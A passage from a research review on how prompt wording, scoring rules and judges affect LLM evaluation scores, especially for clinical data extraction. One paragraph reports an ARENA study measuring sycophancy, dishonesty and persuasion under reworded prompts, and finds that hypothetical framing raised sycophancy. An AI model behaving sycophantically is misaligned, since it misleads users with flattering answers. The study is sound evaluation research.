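| B | 24.6 | 73.1 | 5th to 2nd |
| C | 69.2 | 69.3 | 2nd to 3rd |
| D | 76.9 | 79.4 | 1st, unchanged |
| E | 66.2 | 66.4 | 3rd to 4th |

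Tau is 0.4 here, which Sadjoli and colleagues would count as weak agreement. But the top model stayed the same, and the ranking changed only because of model B. With the original template, B answered "null" in the example the researchers print, and tuning corrected this. The other four models gained 2.5 points or less. A strong argument for tuning is that it improved a model that a fair-minded company would otherwise have rejected, but in this test it did little for models that already followed the instruction.

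The evidence from the other datasets is weaker than it looks from the average. On a set of science questions, four of the five models started within 2.4 points of each other, so a shift of one or two points was enough to change their ranking. The training and validation data for database queries contain 54 of the 56 test examples, so the tuning used nearly all of the test set. The tuned scores published for MMLU match those of a different dataset to the last digit, which must be a mistake. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran the tuning only once per model, as they acknowledge, so another run might have given a different ranking.

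*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that an automatic method for improving prompts reached 95.3% when it received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

A larger comparison with properly separated data also found that rankings change. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks, comparing the standard HELM template with four alternatives. Two of the alternatives searched automatically for the best solved examples, and one of these also searched for the best instruction. With the best method for each model, accuracy rose by 6 points on average and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

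Most of that gain came from asking models to reason step by step, not from how the instruction was phrased. The standard template averaged 60.5%, and the same instruction in a different software framework averaged 61.4%. Adding the request to reason raised the average to 66.2%. The two automatic searches, which used hundreds of labelled examples, reached 66.3%, only 0.1 points higher. Some of the changes in rank were also small. On a hard multiple-choice exam, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, but each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points.

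Tuning can also damage properties that nobody scored. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three automatic tuning methods on questions whose answers had to be a JSON object with citations. Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but the tuned prompts made the model reason at length before the JSON. With replies capped at 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of them ended before giving an answer. This failure disappeared when the cap was 1,024 tokens. An extraction system could easily have similar problems if it tightly limits output length or its parser accepts only JSON.

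The disagreement about tuning affects how to read recent extraction results. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) compared small models they had trained on relation extraction with much larger commercial ones. On general text, the best small model, with half a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.83, while GPT-5.4 had 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.66, both with a minimal instruction and no solved examples. Christou and Tsoumakas say that the result holds under this protocol and does not mean small models are intrinsically stronger. Anyone persuaded by Sadjoli and colleagues would want to see the larger models tested with templates tuned on the same training data before choosing between the small and large models.

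As with the clinicians' instructions, the right score to report depends on how the model will be used. Tuned scores suit a hospital that will process all its notes with one template and has labelled notes to tune it on, but not a general chatbot, where users word their requests differently.

### A random template for every input

Researchers can estimate average performance without running every paraphrase on every input. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for the OpenAI models because a full run was too expensive. They drew one paraphrase at random for each input and scored the whole set, then repeated this 20 times and averaged the results.

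A researcher in relation extraction could do the same with, say, 1,000 sentences and ten templates by picking a random template for each sentence, which takes about as much compute as a single ordinary run. Suppose nine of the templates get 70% of the sentences right and the tenth gets 10%, so the mean is 64%. A researcher who picks one template at random for all the sentences will report about 70% nine times out of ten, and about 10% otherwise. With a random template for each sentence, the result will be close to 64% almost every time, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

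This result doesn't reveal the broken template, though, because ten templates that each got 64% would give the same result. If the researcher records which template each sentence received, about 100 sentences per template are enough to identify the one at 10%, but not to rank the other nine, because each of their scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

Random assignment also hides changes in rank. For the three invented models above, it would put B slightly ahead of C and A well behind both, but it would not show that A is by far the best with template 1. That result is appropriate for a large population of users, but it is the wrong one for a developer who could simply adopt template 1.

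Another problem is that the pooled F1 of a mixture of templates is not the average of their separate F1 scores. Suppose one template returns every relation correctly and another returns nothing. Their F1 scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If each handles half of the sentences, precision is 1.0, recall is about 0.5 and the pooled F1 is about 0.67. Mixed scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not with a published mean over templates.

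### Is it the wording or just another run?

Some of the variation between templates may be due to chance differences between runs, which a small project from July 2026 measured. Participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, had five days to find out whether rephrasing changes the results of alignment evaluations, which test for undesirable behaviour such as dishonesty rather than for accuracy.

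The participants ran 14 models on three tests, which measured honesty, whether a model would try to persuade people when asked, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each starting prompt, including typos and changes of format, tone and framing. Other language models judged the answers. The participants ran every starting prompt 20 times and every variation four times to compare the effect of a new wording with the ordinary differences between runs.

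The results were noisy. The researchers had expected larger models to be steadier and bigger changes of wording to have bigger effects, but they found no clear trend in either direction. An effect that appeared in one model on one test usually did not appear elsewhere. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed the scores of almost all the models more than simply repeating the test did. The same was true of most models on the other two tests, but less clearly.

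The design could detect little except large effects in a single model. The honesty and persuasion tests had two starting prompts each, so a variation produced eight yes-or-no judgements per model. If a model misbehaves half the time, the proportion in eight answers has a standard error of about 18 points, and a variation would have to move the score by nearly 40 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 1,092 combinations of model, variation and test, about 55 would also look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

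One variation, presenting the request as hypothetical, did consistently make models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. It is debatable whether this variation counts as a paraphrase, because a hypothetical question differs slightly in meaning from a real one.

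## How the scoring rule can create differences between templates

Two templates can get the same answer from a model but different scores if one makes the model phrase the answer in a way the scoring program doesn't recognise. In the five-drug example, a template's F1 fell by half because the model included the doses with two of the drug names. If this happens often, the scoring rule, rather than the models, causes part of the gap between templates and some of the rank changes across paraphrases.

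### Fixed rules against a judge

To measure this effect, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Four of the models are open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three are commercial. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. They scored the responses once with each benchmark's usual fixed rule and once with a judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the response and decides whether the response matches the reference answer.

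The fixed rules work quite differently from one another:

- On the multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), the rule ignores what the model writes. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the allowed options and takes the highest.
- On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rule measures word overlap, so "Fifty years" scores only 0.5 against the reference "50 years".
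- On MATH, a program extracts the final answer, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has no fixed rule, so only the judge scored it.

The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the fixed rule, Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates ranged from 25% (chance with four options) to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

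| Benchmark | Models compared | Fixed rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rankings on GPQA were still unstable when the judge scored the answers. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for that benchmark includes the three commercial models, which probably beat the small open ones under almost any template and so make the ranking look more stable.

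The wording of the templates may explain why the fixed rule did so badly on multiple choice. One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The most probable first word is then "I", and a rule that compares the option letters at that point is comparing very small probabilities. Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ for prompts without a proper instruction. Picking the largest of such small values can be close to picking at random.

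Comparing probabilities is sometimes the more stable method. In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, it was much steadier than scoring written answers for Gemma 2 9B, but their prompts contained two solved examples, which show the model that a bare label should come next. A fixed rule therefore seems to work well when every template leads the model to answer in the form the rule requires, or when the rule accepts equivalent answers, as on MATH, where the judge offered no advantage.

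Hua and colleagues also checked whether newer models are just less sensitive to template wording than older ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge instead of the rule reduced the standard deviation across templates from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised mean accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56, so the rule had understated the older model's accuracy too. The study of clinicians' instructions used the same kind of rule for its classification tasks, so some of its large AUROC gaps may come from instructions that made the model start its reply with something other than a label.

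### What people found when they marked the answers

Three undergraduates marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with one another. NarrativeQA is the benchmark most like extraction, because the model has to find a short answer in a long text.

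The students' marks also show that wording still mattered. Only 73% of the sampled questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52% did. Since people marked these answers, a rigid rule cannot explain the other 27%. (On MATH, where the figure was 68%, the templates also used different solved examples, so wording alone may not be responsible.)

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. That reading is generous, but the measure is also strict. If each template had an independent 3% chance of reversing the usual verdict on a question, only 69% of questions would get the same verdict under all 12. A rate of 73% is therefore compatible with fairly rare reversals, and 52% with a reversal rate of about 5% per template. Real reversals probably cluster on questions that are hard for the model.

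As in fact recall, changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the average. The study is therefore good evidence that a judged average from one reasonable template can be trusted, but much weaker evidence that the result for a particular patient's record would stay the same if a doctor reworded the request.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but Hua and colleagues did not vary the wording of the judge's instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) varied it for 25 judge models on 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both ask for a YES or NO answer. Each judge saw every item twice under each wording. The researchers then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical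 prompts from its agreement across the two wordings, so that ordinary randomness would not count as sensitivity to wording.

Rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points when the judge assessed factual accuracy and by 18.1 points when it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Agreement fell less when the judge chose between two passages (3.4 points) or two responses (4.5 points). After accounting for the similarity of models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not show that these two smaller drops exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect.

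These results suggest that, for extraction, it is better to ask a judge whether a returned item matches the reference item than to ask it to rate a whole list. The loss on such a question may be below 5.7 points, since a judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to know whether a statement is true. Using one judging instruction for every template also helps, because an unusually strict wording would then lower every template's score instead of just one.

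### Near misses in extraction

In extraction, the usual problem is a span, or stretch of text, with slightly different boundaries from the reference. Han and colleagues read the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and found that the models often returned a span that contained the annotated one or lay inside it, such as "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan" or "super fast" for "fast". They proposed a soft-matching rule to give credit for these answers:

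1. Find the reference span most similar to the returned span.
2. Check that one of the two contains the other.
3. Accept the match if their similarity is above 0.5, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both spans.

When one span contains the other, the matching characters are the whole of the shorter span. If the shorter has s characters and the longer has l, the condition is 2s / (s + l) > 0.5, so the longer span must be less than three times as long as the shorter (l < 3s).

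"Aspirin 81 mg" (13 characters) counts as a match for "aspirin" (7 characters), so template B in the five-drug example gets the same F1 as template A. "Aspirin 81 mg once daily" (24 characters) fails, although it names the same drug. The rule also accepts some answers it shouldn't. "No history of diabetes" passes as a match for "diabetes", and "Western Australia" passes for "Australia". Han and colleagues list the Australia pair as an example of a near miss, even though the two are different places.

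Soft matching raised GPT-4's F1 on all 12 tasks they compared, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Exact boundaries | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| Names in news text (CoNLL-2003) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Names nested inside other names | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Relations with both entities | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Participants in an event | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Opinion words about a given product feature | 0.57 | 0.73 |

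Specialised systems still scored far higher, for example 0.95 on the news names. Each task used only one prompt, so these results don't show whether soft matching narrows the gap between templates. If soft matching raised every template's score by the same amount, the gap would not change.

*Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested four prompts for extracting the brand, colour, size and material from 200 product descriptions with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored the same outputs by exact match and by a lenient rule. Gemini's F1 ranged from 0.493 to 0.556 under exact match, a gap of 0.063 between the best and worst prompts. Under the lenient rule, the gap was 0.024. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 0.006 under exact match and 0.002 under the lenient rule.

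Gemini's best prompt contained three solved examples, which probably taught the model how the annotators write their labels. Matching that style greatly raises exact-match scores. Under the lenient rule, the prompt's lead over the plain prompt shrank from 0.063 to 0.021. The others add a schema or definitions, so the four prompts contain different amounts of information and are not paraphrases of each other.

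The lenient rule slides the shorter string along the longer one to find the best-fitting position, and accepts the answer if at least 80% of the characters match there. It accepted 737 of the 3,172 answers that exact match had rejected. Dwivedi and Soni treat all 737 as correct, having inspected 50 and found no mistakes, but some of their published examples are doubtful, such as accepting "Purple and silver" for "Purple" and "Mesh and synthetic" for "Mesh". By their formula, "80 mg" would also match "20 mg", because four of the five characters agree. Strict scoring can create false differences between templates, but lenient scoring can also hide real ones, since a template that made a model misread doses could lose no accuracy under this rule.

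As a precaution, researchers can report both strict and relaxed scores, as *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) does. Its relaxed rule counts a match when the labels are the same and one string contains the other. Tan and colleagues have a judge sort each pair of items into four classes: exact, too much detail, too little detail and no match. This separates an answer with extra detail, such as "aspirin 81 mg", from a wrong drug, so a researcher can decide whether the extra detail matters. Researchers can rescore stored outputs without rerunning the extraction model, so they have little reason to rely on a single rule.

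### When a program reads the output

If software has to read the output, a malformed answer is a failure even if a judge would accept it, and a template that produces many malformed answers is worse. It still helps to know whether a low score comes from bad formatting or from misunderstanding, because they need different fixes.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measure the two separately. They asked eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. The answer had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words, and three short phrases copied from the text. They ran one base prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each. To compare categories, they accepted any output with an identifiable category, even if the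 JSON was broken.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Template | Contains readable JSON | Nothing but JSON | Meets every requirement | Same category as base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.6 | 13.6 | 50.3 | – |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 94.1 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9 | 13.5 | 58.0 | 95.4 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 95.3 |

The four templates perform almost equally when judged by category, but two of them fail on more than two-thirds of the items when judged by readable JSON. Chance does not explain this difference, because the base prompt gave readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of items. A parser that accepted only bare JSON would have rejected at least 84% of the outputs for every model and template, but a program that extracts the JSON from the surrounding text would recover most of the rejected outputs from the base prompt.

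Qwen probably failed because some paraphrases left out part of the required output format. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 both say that the three phrases must be a list, while paraphrases 1 and 3 say only that the field must contain three phrases. In the failed output that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the category is right, but the model wrote the phrases without the square brackets that mark a list in JSON. The missing instruction can't explain all the failures, because Llama-3-8B failed mostly on paraphrases 1 and 2 and did well on paraphrase 3.

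Five of the eight models produced readable JSON for at least 84% of items with every template. Olmo-3-7B was inconsistent in both its categories and its format, but it was also inconsistent when given the same prompt three times.

Software can force a model's output to follow a schema, which removes most of these failures. When Tenckhoff and colleagues added this to a prompt that already contained the schema, unreadable outputs across their models fell from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values or extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise occurred because these errors can be counted only in readable outputs. But completely correct outputs also fell, from 7,791 to 7,646 overall and from 433 to 364 of 995 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Enforcing the schema therefore scores better overall if the rule counts readable outputs, but slightly worse if it counts completely correct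 ones.

How much format contributes to the gap between templates probably depends on the size of the model and the schema. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for document extraction, format failures dominated the scores of models below 4 billion parameters. One 2-billion-parameter model was 91.5% accurate on the documents where its format was valid. Larger models mostly make errors in the values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% on text. *ExtractBench* (2026) found 90% valid output but a pass rate of only 12.5% in one of its domains. None of the leading models it tested produced valid output for its 369-field financial schema, so larger models can still fail on format.

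### Templates that leave the task unstated

According to Pecher and colleagues, much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from minimal prompts, which don't state the task properly and so leave the model unsure what to produce. The average probability of the allowed labels under a prompt correlated with that prompt's accuracy at 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but at only 0.34 for LLaMA-2-13B.

They also tested whether minimal prompts only hide an answer that the model has already worked out. They trained a simple classifier to predict the right label from the model's internal activations at each layer. On sentiment and news classification, the classifier did about equally well with minimal and full prompts, which suggests that the activations contained information that did not appear in the output. On multiple-choice questions, it was about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts. There, the minimal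 prompt had impaired the model's processing, so a better scoring rule could not have recovered all of the lost accuracy.

When the researchers compared label probabilities, every model scored lower on news classification with full instructions than with minimal prompts. Adding two solved examples per category improved scores most consistently, especially with instruction-tuned models.

Format problems can also make a new method look better than it is. Li and colleagues (2026) trained a router, a small network that decides which layers of a language model to skip or repeat for each question, and reported higher accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gain and found that it came only from repairing the format of the model's answers. Using one fixed choice of layers for all questions did better than the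 router. With a prompt that already secured the format, the router's first choice for every model was to run it normally, without skipping or repeating layers.

Pecher and colleagues did not test extraction, where a template can omit many more details. With a thirty-field schema, it can leave unclear what belongs in each field, such as whether a drug's name includes its dose. Specifying whether to include the dose would take a few words and prevent the mistake in the five-drug example under any scoring rule.

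## Wording, model and schema compared on hospital discharge summaries

The clinicians' instructions changed scores a lot, but only on small models from 2023. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Murin also varied two other choices in building an extraction system, the model and the level of detail in the schema, so their effects can be compared with the effect of wording.

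### Three templates for one schema

The texts are discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV database, written by hospital staff when a patient leaves. For each summary, the model fills in 17 flags, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, lives alone or got a referral to cardiac rehabilitation. A flag can be "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" requires an explicit negative, such as "patient denies alcohol use", while "not documented" means the summary doesn't mention the subject. The model also picks every applicable reason for the admission from a list of 47 and names one of them as the main reason.

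Template A is a prose description, template B has the model look for evidence first, and template C is a questionnaire. Much of their text is the same, including the definitions of the 47 reasons and a long passage on when to avoid the answer "other". Murin set the temperature to zero, left reasoning mode off, and ran all three templates on the same 1,500 summaries with both models. The small model also processed a larger pool of 6,500 summaries.

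Before these runs, Murin reconciled the templates. An automated procedure looked for fields where template C kept differing from A and B on 150 summaries, and GPT-5.4 rewrote C to remove the differences. The targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. Agreement was just as high on 150 new summaries, so the improvement was not limited to the first set. Three engineers working separately would not reconcile their templates, so their outputs would probably differ more than Murin's did.

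### Cohen's kappa

Most summaries don't mention most of the 17 subjects, so two templates can agree very often just by answering "not documented" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two templates fill in the rehabilitation flag for 100 summaries:

| | Template 2: yes | Template 2: no | Template 2: not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Template 1: yes** | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
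| **Template 1: no** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Template 1: not documented** | 1 | 4 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9 | 81 | 100 |

They agree on 9 + 5 + 70 = 84 summaries, so the observed agreement is 0.84. If each template gave its answers at random but at the same rates, both would choose "not documented" for 0.75 × 0.81 = 61% of summaries. Adding the same products for "yes" and "no" brings the agreement expected by chance to 0.63. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the templates achieve:

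κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Merging "no" and "not documented" into a single answer removes 14 of the 16 disagreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.98, expected agreement to 0.82 and kappa to 0.89. But merging can lower kappa when two templates agree well on which summaries contain a denial and disagree about the few "yes" cases, because it discards the agreement about denials and keeps the disagreement about "yes". Kappa fell for a few of Murin's flags, including the one for do-not-resuscitate orders.

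Murin calculated kappa for each flag and each pair of templates and reported the median. Kappa is unreliable when "yes" is very rare, so the comparison of the two models leaves out one flag, lack of social support.

Murin measured agreement because nobody had labelled these summaries by hand. A high kappa means rewording the template would produce much the same data, but the data could still be wrong. If only one answer can be right, at least one template is wrong whenever two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement.

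### Silence and denial

The table shows how much the output changed when Murin changed the template and when Murin changed the model but kept the template.

| Output | New template, GPT-5.4-nano | New template, GPT-5.4 | New model, same template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags with three answers (median kappa) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.32–0.43 |
| Flags with "no" and "not documented" merged (median kappa) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68–0.70 |
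| Main admission reason (% of summaries with a different answer) | 26–32 | 11–12 | 46–48 |

Most disagreements between templates were over whether a summary denied something ("no") or didn't mention it ("not documented"). In the pool of 6,500 summaries, the small model's outputs contained 24,523 disagreements, and merging these two answers removed 68.6% of them. Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". If Murin counted every pair of templates separately, there were 331,500 comparisons, and the templates disagreed on about 7% of them before merging and 2% after.

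Murin hypothesizes that the schema requires a distinction the model does not draw consistently. The 68.6% alone can't establish this, because merging any two answers removes the disagreements between them. Conflicting rules in the templates are another possible cause. If a patient was delirious but had no dementia, templates A and C require "no" for cognitive impairment, while template B allows either "no" or "not documented". For discharges delayed by non-medical problems, template A never allows "no", while B and C do. Only template C has a long warning to use "no" sparingly, even when findings are normal.

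Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from different definitions of the task. Cognitive impairment was one of the flags whose kappa rose most after merging. But kappa also rose a lot for shock and cardiac rehabilitation, whose definitions vary little between templates, so conflicting definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The two models had nearly equal medians on the three-answer flags but differed widely on individual flags. Kappa was 0.42 higher with GPT-5.4 than with the small model for cognitive impairment, but 0.40 lower for acute kidney injury. Merging "no" and "not documented" put GPT-5.4 ahead by 0.06 on kidney injury too. Of Murin's two explanations for such reversals, the one that fits the numbers better is that the larger model agrees with itself more about whether a finding is present and slightly less about whether its absence is stated. This may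 be because a more capable model follows each template's own rules more closely, so conflicts between the rules have more effect. Murin also suggests that GPT-5.4 rarely confuses "no" with "not documented", but that can't be right, because merging them helped GPT-5.4 much more than the small model.

Other recent models also do worse when a record lacks the answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports scores for 16 models on questions about patient records, separated into "yes", "no" and "lack". "Lack" appears to cover questions that the record has too little evidence to answer. All 16 models scored lower on "lack" than on "yes", and 13 scored lower on it than on "no". Model size mattered most for "lack", where GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.18 below GPT-5.4, compared with only 0.01 below on "no". A larger model may therefore answer these questions correctly more often, even if its answers depend just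 as much on the template.

Reference labels exist for information that a note doesn't mention. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,746 Italian emergency notes for which clinicians filled in a 132-item form, leaving an item as "unknown" when the note gave no evidence for it. Running several templates on data like these would show which ones correctly handle missing information, as well as whether they agree.

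### The main reason for admission

Changing the template changed the main admission reason on about one summary in eight with GPT-5.4, but on more than one in four with the small model. Changing the model changed it on nearly half. Murin concludes that the model matters several times more than the wording. The ratio is about four if the comparison uses the wording effect for GPT-5.4, but only about 1.6 if it uses the effect for the small model. (The small model's figures also come from the larger pool of summaries.)

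Many of the changes involved catch-all categories. The small model assigned 44% of its reasons to these categories, and GPT-5.4 assigned 26%. Wording also affected their use, even though all three templates contain the same advice on avoiding "other". The small model chose "other" for 26% of summaries with template A, 28% with template B and 17% with template C. But it chose another catch-all, for unexplained symptoms, most often with template C.

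Answers were much more consistent for fields with clearer categories. The small model gave the same answer under different templates on 96–97% of summaries for how independently the patient could function, and on 95–97% for mental status. Agreement was 70–84% for the patient's condition at discharge, where "stable", "unchanged" and "improved" can all describe the same person.

With template A, the two models chose different main reasons on 46% of summaries. If each summary has one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 46%. For example, if GPT-5.4 was wrong on 10% of summaries, the small model was wrong on at least 36%. But a single right answer is doubtful for a patient who arrives with heart failure and pneumonia.

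Billing codes provide a rough check on accuracy. For acute kidney injury, the small model's kappa with the codes was 0.77 or 0.78 under every template, so wording made almost no difference. For fractures, the small model picked the fracture category in only 9% of admissions where a fracture was the primary code. The category made up 0.3% of the small model's reasons and 2.9% of GPT-5.4's, which suggests that the small model was missing most fractures. Murin instead attributes the 9% figure to codes and summaries capturing different things.

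### How far the comparison can go

Murin's result compares a large change of model with a fairly small change of template. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano come from one company but differ greatly in size. Two full-sized models from different companies might agree more or less often than these two. The three templates are long and detailed, share most of their definitions, and had already gone through a round of reconciliation. A doctor's one-line request would differ from any of them much more than they differ from each other.

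Reasoning mode might make a model less dependent on the template by letting it work through a summary before answering, but Murin's study can't show whether it does. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* found that models with improved reasoning, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, were the most accurate of seven GPT models on a similar task, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording.

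Murin ran each template only once per summary, reasoning that a temperature of zero removes chance from the output. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) found support for this in lung disease notes. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, they asked their models every question ten times, and the models with a temperature of zero gave the same answer nearly 100% of the time. Random variation therefore probably explains little of the disagreement between Murin's templates.

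### Extraction studies with reference labels

Several 2026 studies score clinical extraction against human labels, but most of them compare prompting strategies, which change what the model knows or does, and not wordings of the same request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, tested 12 open models on 1,000 short complaints from patients in Wuhan. Two trained raters marked six symptoms in each complaint. One template had no role description, one had task instructions and a format but no examples, and one added solved examples. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the six symptoms, for five of the models:

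| Model | No role | Instructions only | With examples | Best–worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14b | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7b | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-1b | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The gap in F1 between a model's best and worst strategy averages 0.17 across the 12 models, although Zhang and colleagues call the gains from changing strategy small in their abstract. The template with examples was the sole winner for six models, the one with instructions only for three, and the one without a role description for two. The choice of strategy could also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3-1.7b beat the larger Qwen3-8b by 0.07 with instructions only, but trailed it by 0.26 without a role description.

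The choice of model still mattered more overall. With instructions only, F1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 across the 12 models. Formatting may explain part of that range, because the scoring program counted unreadable replies as "no symptoms".

In Chen and colleagues' study of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs, twelve models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 clinic notes. Three specialists agreed on the reference answers. Accuracy ranged from 70.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and the specialists averaged 96.2% when scored individually. Seven models did not differ significantly from the specialists in accuracy, and those seven were within two points of one another. If Murin had compared two models this close, changing the model might have affected accuracy no more than changing the template.

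Chen's team started with simple questions, such as whether the patient had the disease. These did badly on ten practice notes, so a specialist added rules until GPT-4o got every practice answer right. The final template for that question lists scan findings and drugs that count as a "yes", and it requires "no" when the note mentions none of them. It therefore gives the model a new definition of the disease as well as new wording, and the rule for "no" avoids Murin's main source of disagreement. The specialist tuned all the templates on GPT-4o, which may have put the other companies' models at a disadvantage.

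The schema also affected accuracy. gpt-oss-120b was 91.1% accurate when it had to choose among seven types of lung disease in one question, and 97.5% accurate on the yes-or-no questions. Some of the difference may come from the template, because Chen and colleagues did not refine the seven-way version on practice notes.

Human readers also disagree about what a note contains. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a neurologist and a student marked 17 kinds of symptom as present or absent in 100 notes and disagreed on 9.7% of the 1,700 decisions. Murin's templates disagreed on roughly 2% of the merged flags, though those flags cover different subjects and may well be easier to judge. Two templates can agree more often than two people do, probably because the same model reads the note both times and makes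 the same mistakes.

### Optimizing a template for stability

Automatic methods for improving templates usually aim only for accuracy. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, add a penalty for answers that change under paraphrase. For a template P, the method tries to maximize

J(P) = λ₁ × accuracy − λ₂ × flip rate

The flip rate is the average share of examples whose answer changes when a paraphrase replaces P. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. Each round has four steps:

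1. Measure the template's accuracy, have a language model write three paraphrases of it, and measure the flip rate.
2. Collect the examples that the model got wrong and those whose answers flipped.
3. Give these examples to a language model and ask it for new candidate templates.
4. Adopt the best candidate if its J is higher than the current template's.

On three tasks, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared equal weights of 0.5 with a version that ignored flips. The applicability task is to judge whether a patient's chart supports a clinician's instruction, the correctness task is to judge whether a clinician would accept a model's answer to such an instruction, and the third is to identify the subtype of multiple sclerosis recorded in a note. Only the third is extraction in the usual sense. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

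| Task | Model | Accuracy, accuracy-only | Accuracy, joint | Flip rate, accuracy-only | Flip rate, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 | 64.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
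| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
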